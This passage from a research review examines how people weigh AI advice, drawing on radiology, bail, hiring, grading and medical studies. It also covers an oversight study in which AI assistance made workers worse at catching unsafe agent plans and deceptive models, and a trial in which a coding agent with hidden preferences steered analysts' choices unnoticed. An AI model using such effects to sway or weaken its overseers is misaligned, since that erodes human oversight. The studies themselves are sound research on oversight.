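People may also overestimate their own accuracy. In an interview for Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, the economist Alex Moehring described an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. Moehring and his co-authors compared these decisions with what an ideal reasoner would have done with the same information, and found that most of the gap came from fact-checkers treating their own information as more accurate than it was. Radiologists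 in a separate experiment discounted the AI's advice for a different reason. They judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI's too little weight.

Discounting may also be sensible caution. Participants in these experiments often know almost nothing about the advisor, who may have been careless or want to mislead them. Bailey and colleagues cite an argument by Yaniv and Kleinberger that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice from an average advisor than to the benefit of good advice. A small risk can justify a large discount. Suppose an advisor is normally as accurate as the judge, with a typical error of 10, but one answer in ten is careless, with a typical error of 30. If the judge cannot tell which answers are careless, the best fixed weight on the advice is 0.36, almost exactly what people give a neutrally described advisor.

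This defence doesn't apply to an AI that has been tested on similar cases, because its measured error already includes its worst answers. A reviewer who discounts its advice further for possible carelessness counts those answers twice. The defence would apply if the AI might behave differently in use than in testing.

The three explanations could all be true, and we can't tell them apart from the average weight alone. If people discount advice out of caution, they should listen more to an advisor with better credentials, and they do. But overconfidence can explain why the weight reaches only 48% even for those advisors.

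### Advice from machines

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants in their experiments chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The review *Advice taking in medical decision making* describes the aversion as intolerance of an algorithm's errors, which people would forgive more readily in a human.

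Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. In their experiments, people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker among professional forecasters and when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In a reanalysis, Himmelstein and Budescu found that the preference arose because people more often adopted the algorithm's advice outright. People who compromised between the advice and their own opinion didn't move further towards an algorithm's advice than towards a person's. They found this pattern among both experts and lay people.

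Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm fail and Logg and colleagues' participants had not. More recent work with numerical advice, including Darrah, Cheung and colleagues' conference paper *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, also points towards appreciation. But a professional who reviews an AI's output every day sees its mistakes, has relevant expertise and compares its answers with their own. Each of these conditions made people less favourable to algorithms in the earlier experiments, so results from members of the public seeing an algorithm's advice for the first time may overstate how much weight such a professional will give to an AI's advice.

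An overseer can also be an AI model, and models have inconsistent preferences too. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapted Dietvorst and colleagues' betting design. Language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. But after seeing examples of both parties' predictions, most bet on the algorithm, even though the human's overall record was equally good. The paper tested models that are several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

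In experiments with newer AI advisors, people gave advice a weight close to the older average. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. When participants received two recommendations at once, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people kept relying on their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate.

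People can give an AI far too much weight when they have no firm opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. The results show that people's tendency to discount advice offers little protection against bad advice when they have no answer of their own. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether people trust AI too much in general.

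People can also prefer one advisor to another without being influenced more by it. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment measures influence rather than accuracy, because no donation is objectively correct.

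Maier and colleagues conclude that the chatbot accommodated its users' views, which may be one reason it lacked influence. When they asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Someone who treats such a chatbot's agreement as an independent second opinion is partly counting their own opinion twice.

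### The radiology experiment

People can count shared evidence twice whenever they and an AI look at the same thing, even if the AI doesn't flatter its users. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this in professional radiologists.

The 227 participants read chest X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford's hospital system. For each patient, they gave the probability of several abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Along with the X-ray, they sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, sometimes an AI's predictions, and sometimes both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, which based its predictions on the patient's X-ray alone. Before starting, participants read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

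To see how individual radiologists changed their minds, the researchers compared judgments of the same patient with and without AI. One group read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another group read each patient first without the AI and then with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai Hospital set the diagnostic standard. An "accurate" answer in this experiment is therefore one that agrees with expert opinion.

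The AI agreed with the standard better than 78% of the participants did. The researchers measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own judgments scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Some of it probably came from the clinical history, since seeing it reduced their average error by 4%.

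Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Accuracy also rose among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

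Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds of the radiologist's own judgment)

An ideal reasoner has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. The radiologists' estimated d was 0.88, close to ideal, but their b was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI contributes new evidence that is six times as likely if the abnormality is present. The radiologist should raise the estimate to 60%, but one with the estimated weights would raise it only to 32%. The paper calls this *automation neglect*, and Moehring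 calls it AI neglect. The 0.26 applies to the strength of evidence, not to the distance between two estimates, so it is not a weight of advice.

AI neglect explains why the radiologists did worse than they could have, but not why some of their judgments got worse. Someone who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and does better than if they had ignored it. The model therefore needs a second error to explain the harm. In the version that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The paper calls this *signal dependence neglect*, a general form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled.

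Treating shared evidence as new can make a person adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then reports 30%. Since 30% is twice the usual rate, the report looks like further evidence of the abnormality, and a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise their estimate to about 56%. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account. If the AI usually reports 50% for patients with such a shadow, a report of 30% is evidence against the abnormality, and the radiologist should lower their estimate.

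This kind of conflict arose in 22.5% of the experiment's judgments, where the AI's prediction pointed one way on its own and the other way given what the radiologist already knew. Access to the AI made those judgments worse, increasing their average distance from the standard by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, both readings of the prediction pointed the same way and double-counting would not make the radiologist overshoot, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, overshooting was possible, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects nearly cancel out, which matches the lack of any average benefit.

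The evidence for AI neglect is stronger than the evidence for double counting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found similar neglect in its own participants, and the low weight appears in every version of the radiology model, with b between 0.25 and 0.53. The researchers inferred double counting from which version fit best, a comparison they had not registered in advance. But double counting predicts the harm from uncertain predictions, which neglect alone cannot produce. The results held under several other definitions of the diagnostic standard, and paying for accuracy made no significant difference.

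The experiment is weaker evidence about today's AI because CheXpert gave only probabilities, whereas a current model can describe an image and answer questions. Most participants also lacked long experience with the tool, and 48% of them improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would fix the errors and whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

### How much harm double counting does

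Kong, Lyu and colleagues at MIT studied both errors in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (November 2026). The paper extends the shared-clue model of Amin and colleagues, who are among its co-authors, to yes-or-no decisions. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and the person may notice all, some or none of it. Separately, the person may give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. The paper calls this weighting *trust*.

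A person who ignores the overlap between their clues and the AI's can end up less accurate with the AI than without it. If they fully trust the AI, this can happen once they already have more than half of its clues. For example, if they have 90% of the AI's clues, the AI makes them less accurate when it has less than 80% as many clues as they do. For someone who is right 76% of the time alone, the loss in this example is at most about one percentage point. In the model, this loss can't occur when the AI is more capable than the person. Someone reviewing a more capable AI instead risks being less accurate than the AI alone.

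A calculation with the paper's formulas shows how the two errors contribute to that shortfall. Suppose an AI has all of a person's clues and an equal number of others, so the overlap is one half. The person alone is right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.1%. An ideal reasoner would defer to the AI. A person who trusts the AI fully but counts the shared clues twice is right 82.9% of the time. If the same person also gives the AI's evidence only 28.5% of its proper weight, accuracy falls to 80.1%. Double counting therefore lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points in this example, and low trust lowers it by another 2.8.

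Low trust can partly protect people from double counting when the AI is weak and repeats what they know, so Kong and colleagues warn against raising trust everywhere. But when the AI is at least as capable as the person, this protection disappears, and anything less than full trust only adds to the loss.

The 28.5% figure comes from Kong and colleagues' analysis of ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. The usable data covered 315 workers and 389 questions. Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI, even though they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

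| AI model | AI alone | Worker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while the small difference between workers with Llama and Llama alone could be due to chance. Workers treated the two models much the same, so their involvement reduced accuracy only for the better model.

MIT's announcement of the study, Zewe (2026), *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, leads with double counting and says that even the most capable assistant won't help people who don't realise it is repeating what they know. That result comes from the model, and the ChatBench data offer little support for it. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little information to count twice, and the data rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. Overlap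 was higher in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Radiologists and an AI looking at the same image probably share much more information, so the radiology experiment is better evidence that double counting does harm.

The harm from low trust is clearer in the ChatBench answers. When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers chose GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the weaker model, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The rule used only two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which apparently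 helped them recognise when it was wrong.

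## Overruling a better system: evidence from courts, firms and clinics

In the experiments described so far, researchers had a reference answer for every case, so they could count the good and bad overrides. Courts and employers usually can't, because their records rarely show what would have happened if the system's choice had been followed. When a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released, and when a manager turns down an applicant with a high test score, nobody sees how well the applicant would have done the job.

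### Measuring the overrides of bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) worked around this problem for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. These judges decide whether a defendant goes free until trial. The law lets them consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores that risk from facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests, and recommends release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode the algorithm in 18% of them. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

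Judges differ in strictness as well as skill. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see less misconduct than one who releases nearly everybody, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because they preferred more or fewer releases would match this benchmark exactly, so any difference must come from the judge ranking defendants differently.

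The missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants, and agree on 72 of them. Court records show how the eight defendants released only by the judge behaved. The eight whom only the algorithm would release are in jail, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. They may differ from released defendants with similar scores, because the judge may have had a good reason to jail them.

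The researchers used the court's rota to get round this problem. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so all judges face about the same mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show how that whole group behaves. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among those released against the share of the group released. They then fitted a straight line and read off its value at 100% release, which estimates the misconduct rate if everyone up to that score were released. They repeated this for other scores to get a benchmark for every judge's release rate.

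Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm at the same release rates, a difference equal to 15% of the average misconduct rate. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random.

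The comparison with random release is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, against six for the other. It also relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the judges released everyone. The rate was 15.9% among the 83% who were released, which implies that it would be only about 9% among those jailed. That would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released, which is possible, but an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change the 9% by about six points. The comparison with the algorithm needs less extrapolation, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. A more cautious version of the method still put at least 87% of judges below the algorithm.

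Different priorities don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others were not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

The algorithm was a simple points system. A machine-learning model using the same inputs cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and the estimated share of judges who did worse than the system rose to 95%.

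For researchers who can run an experiment, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) sets out a more direct method. It randomly selects which cases come with an AI recommendation, then compares decisions by people alone, by the AI alone and by people with the AI.

### What the better judges did differently

Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for noise, so luck doesn't explain the differences between judges.

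To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others, a broader group than the best 10%. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. Years of experience made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

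The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicts much misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

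Weaker judges also reacted to dramatic but irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate rose by only 0.2 points. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive but not firm.

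In the shared-clue model, a weaker reviewer can improve on a system only with evidence that the system lacks. All the judges had such evidence, because they read the same kind of report, which included details that the algorithm ignored. This extra evidence made most judges' decisions worse.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that fill low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rates applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone. The main measure of success was how long a new worker stayed. Of the workers who had left, half did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

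The test itself helped, as workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after accounting for location and date. The researchers could make this comparison because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted *exceptions*, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. They divided each manager's exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. The average rate was about 22%. A manager whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above that of colleagues at the same location hired workers who stayed for 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. At locations with a rate one standard deviation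 above the average, the benefit of introducing the test fell from about 26% to about 9%.

The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the manager offered the job to a green applicant who turned it down. But the pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

Some applicants whom managers first passed over were hired in a later month, which allows a rare comparison with the applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, gives no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays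 in exchange for faster workers.

Unlike the bail study, this one has no estimate of how well the system would do alone. It compares managers with one another, so a firm that hired strictly by the test might do better or worse than its most careful managers. The study also did not randomly assign managers more or less freedom to overrule the test. A manager's impressions may be more useful when the job requires complex skills. The override rate is also an unreliable guide to the quality of overrides. It predicted worse hires at these firms, but in the bail court it did not predict how well a judge performed.

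### Teachers who leave a wrong grade standing

Professionals can also override too little. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade.

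Teachers who saw the harsh grade gave final grades an average of 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought the harsh grade came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the colleague average. For the lenient grade, the averages were 1.9 points with a colleague and 1.8 with an AI, with no detectable difference between them.

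The AI label therefore made one kind of error slightly more likely to remain. The bigger problem was that teachers corrected too little under both labels. They could work out the right grade from the list in front of them, yet on average they removed only about half of a three-point error when the grade was too harsh, and less when it was too generous.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harsh grading as a sign that the AI was competent. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading the work. The AI label seemed to matter most among younger and more technologically confident teachers, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

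Every proposed grade was wrong, so the experiment measures only how well teachers catch errors, not how often they would change a correct grade to a wrong one. It does suggest that an organisation shouldn't assume its reviewers catch every kind of error equally often, because people who reliably notice when a system is too generous may still let overly strict decisions through.

### Trials of doctors with language models

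Medical trials can include a score for the AI working alone, which the hiring study lacked. In the best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave fifty doctors written cases. Some doctors had only their usual reference sources, and the others also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

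The doctors in this trial could consult GPT-4 as a tool, but they did not start from a finished diagnosis that they could accept or change. The trial therefore does not show that they overruled a better system, although it is often taken as evidence that doctors make such a system's results worse. Goh and colleagues proposed that some doctors wrote poor prompts, some stuck to their first ideas and some dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Doctors need better access to a model if they never get the right answer out of it, and a reason to defer if they see the answer and reject it.

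Later results were more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors chose the next steps in patients' care in five cases, again with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. Assisted doctors also matched the AI alone, approximately, in *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in which an AI wrote a synthesis of its own opinion and the doctor's.

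According to the review, the two GPT-4 trials differed in their tasks and scoring, so the better result doesn't prove that doctors had learned to use the model. A tie with the model also doesn't mean that the doctors improved its answers, because accepting those answers unchanged would have produced the same score without the extra two minutes.

### The case against human correction in medicine

Emanuel and his co-authors use results like these to predict that doctors who correct a superior AI will make care worse. In their *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), they argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose their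 skills.

Much of their evidence supports the claim that AI alone outperforms doctors. Medical Economics lists several of the studies. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors on 302 of those cases. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 trial, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. None of these comparisons includes a doctor correcting the AI, so they cannot show that correction does harm.

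On that point, the essay cites both the 2024 meta-analysis and the gap in performance between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it. It also cites algorithm aversion, which appeared in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among highly trained experts. The fact-checkers who overrode an AI that was 95% confident fit this account. The Greek teachers fit it less well, because they corrected harsh grades less when the grades came from an AI than when they came from a colleague.

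The essay also draws an analogy with chess. Deep Blue, a computer, beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone had surpassed even the best human-computer teams. The analogy supports the prediction that human help eventually stops being useful. But it also implies that the best teams stayed ahead of computers for years after computers had overtaken people, so a system can be better than its reviewer and still benefit from review. Chess also differs from medicine because both players see the whole board, so the human partner has no private information, while a doctor can get some by examining the patient.

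According to a synopsis by epocrates, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay treats radiology as an exception, where people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. That is hard to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average.

The synopsis also reports that the essay dismisses an 83-study meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The same objection applies to the GPT-4 trial. Stronger models would probably add to the case that AI is better alone, but old trials can't show how well doctors work with them.

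The essay relies mostly on simulated cases, and two of its co-authors have a commercial interest in medical AI. That interest is a reason to check which studies they left out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Replies from doctors

The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes a framework the association had just prepared, which keeps doctors central to care and responsible for clinical judgment and human connection. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. This is mainly an argument about doctors' role, and it provides no evidence that a doctor's corrections would make a superior system's diagnoses more accurate.

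The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines. He argues that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that better steps don't always produce healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where decision support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Because the AI in that trial assisted clinicians, its advice may have done little for patients, or the clinicians may not have acted on the advice that mattered. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that language models match or beat doctors on selected reasoning tasks, but that this does not establish that they are safe or effective with real patients.

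The physician Vinay Prasad described the online reaction from colleagues to Emanuel's essay as fierce, but called its central claim "absolutely possible". In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel said that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it.

Ranji proposes comparing AI, clinicians and teams of both in real care, and measuring what happens to patients. According to Medical Economics, rules on liability, regulation and payment limit testing of AI alone in live clinics. A hospital could still learn much about diagnosis by recording the AI's answer before the doctor sees it, then checking the AI's and the doctor's answers against later test results. This would directly measure the catch rate and the false-override rate. For treatment, the hospital would have the same gap in its data as the bail court, because nobody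 sees how a patient would have fared on the treatment the doctor rejected.

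## Accepting wrong answers, and what helps people know when to defer

A reviewer who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged, even though checking 1,000 decisions at five minutes each takes 83 hours. The organisation also comes to believe that a person has checked every decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. If a hospital tests its system less because it counts on its doctors to catch the errors, patients may be less safe than with no review at all.

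Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary which says that clinicians' involvement counts as oversight only if they have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A reviewer who has all of these can still accept wrong answers.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence, sometimes even against one's own correct judgment. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues documented it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. A related problem is complacency, in which busy operators monitor a system less closely the more they trust it.

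This is compatible with the finding that people give advice too little weight, because the same person can make both mistakes. A reviewer who sides with the AI in 70% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, rejects too many of its correct answers and accepts too many of its wrong ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how AI assistance affects the errors people catch. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and other institutions. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled those an AI overseer might face, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three workers answered each question in each of three conditions, and the researchers used the most common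 answer.

In one condition the workers had no help. In another, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and did not show its confidence. In the last, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the worker.

Workers' overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the split questions. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, workers' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On the questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. The results with Gemini were similar. Workers' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the others.

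Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. If the workers' answers had replaced Sonnet's, unassisted workers would have corrected 127 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 155 new ones for every 1,000 questions. Workers who saw its candidates would have corrected about 71 and introduced about 107. Assistance made the workers' answers more like Sonnet's, so they would have introduced about 48 fewer errors but also corrected about 56 fewer.

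Help made workers more accurate on safe plans but less accurate on detailed unsafe ones, which is a bad trade for an overseer whose main job is to stop dangerous actions. Workers correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 84.9% when they worked through split questions, and 81.2% when they saw candidate answers.

Offering alternatives did little to help workers escape a wrong answer. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, workers who chose from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Picking at random from three candidates would have found it a third of the time. So something was pulling the workers towards Sonnet's mistake, perhaps a more persuasive rationale or a feature of the question that misleads both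 people and models. The split questions had a different problem. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so workers mostly checked its answers instead of supplying their own.

The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and did not establish that they had assigned workers at random, so the groups may have differed. They also scored workers against answers that the models produced separately from the advice. On two of the eight datasets, those models could search the web and the assistants could not, so some of the change may reflect poorer advice. On the cultural questions, the software that read the answers at first silently dropped 25.8% of the unassisted ratings and almost none from the split-question condition. The researchers found and corrected this error, which had accounted for most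 of the apparent benefit of splitting the questions.

### When no answer is the right one

Shi and colleagues could identify wrong answers because every question had a reference answer, which many expert decisions lack. For example, an analyst may have to choose between two sound ways to measure a result when no fact settles which is better. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand their work to an AI agent still make these decisions themselves.

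Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate the effect of an advisory programme on farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. The work required each analyst to make four choices about method, all between two defensible options. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that one choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

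For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the work took about an hour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not distort the data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no influence. Even when analysts had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the chance that they would switch by 53 percentage points. The agent's preference on the final recommendation, set by a separate coin flip, had a much smaller effect that could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common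 one. The researchers call this last analysis exploratory.

Few analysts described this influence afterwards. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

It is hard to call this over-reliance, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who followed the agent and measured yield per hectare made a reasonable choice, and so did one who followed the opposite advice. The agent also gave honest reasons, and changing one's mind for a good reason isn't an error. The trial can measure only influence, meaning how often an analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way, which was roughly seven times in ten.

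That much influence can do harm even when every choice is defensible. If a thousand analysts use the same agent, their studies may all use the method it prefers, when they would otherwise have used a mixture. Two analysts reaching the same conclusion is then weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may have followed the agent's advice. Analysts who forget that the agent influenced their decision also can't allow for that influence.

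The sample was small. The cooperative was also fictional, and analysts might resist more when their own research is at stake. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The rate could therefore differ from 86% in other settings, but chance alone cannot explain an effect this large.

### Measuring whether people defer at the right times

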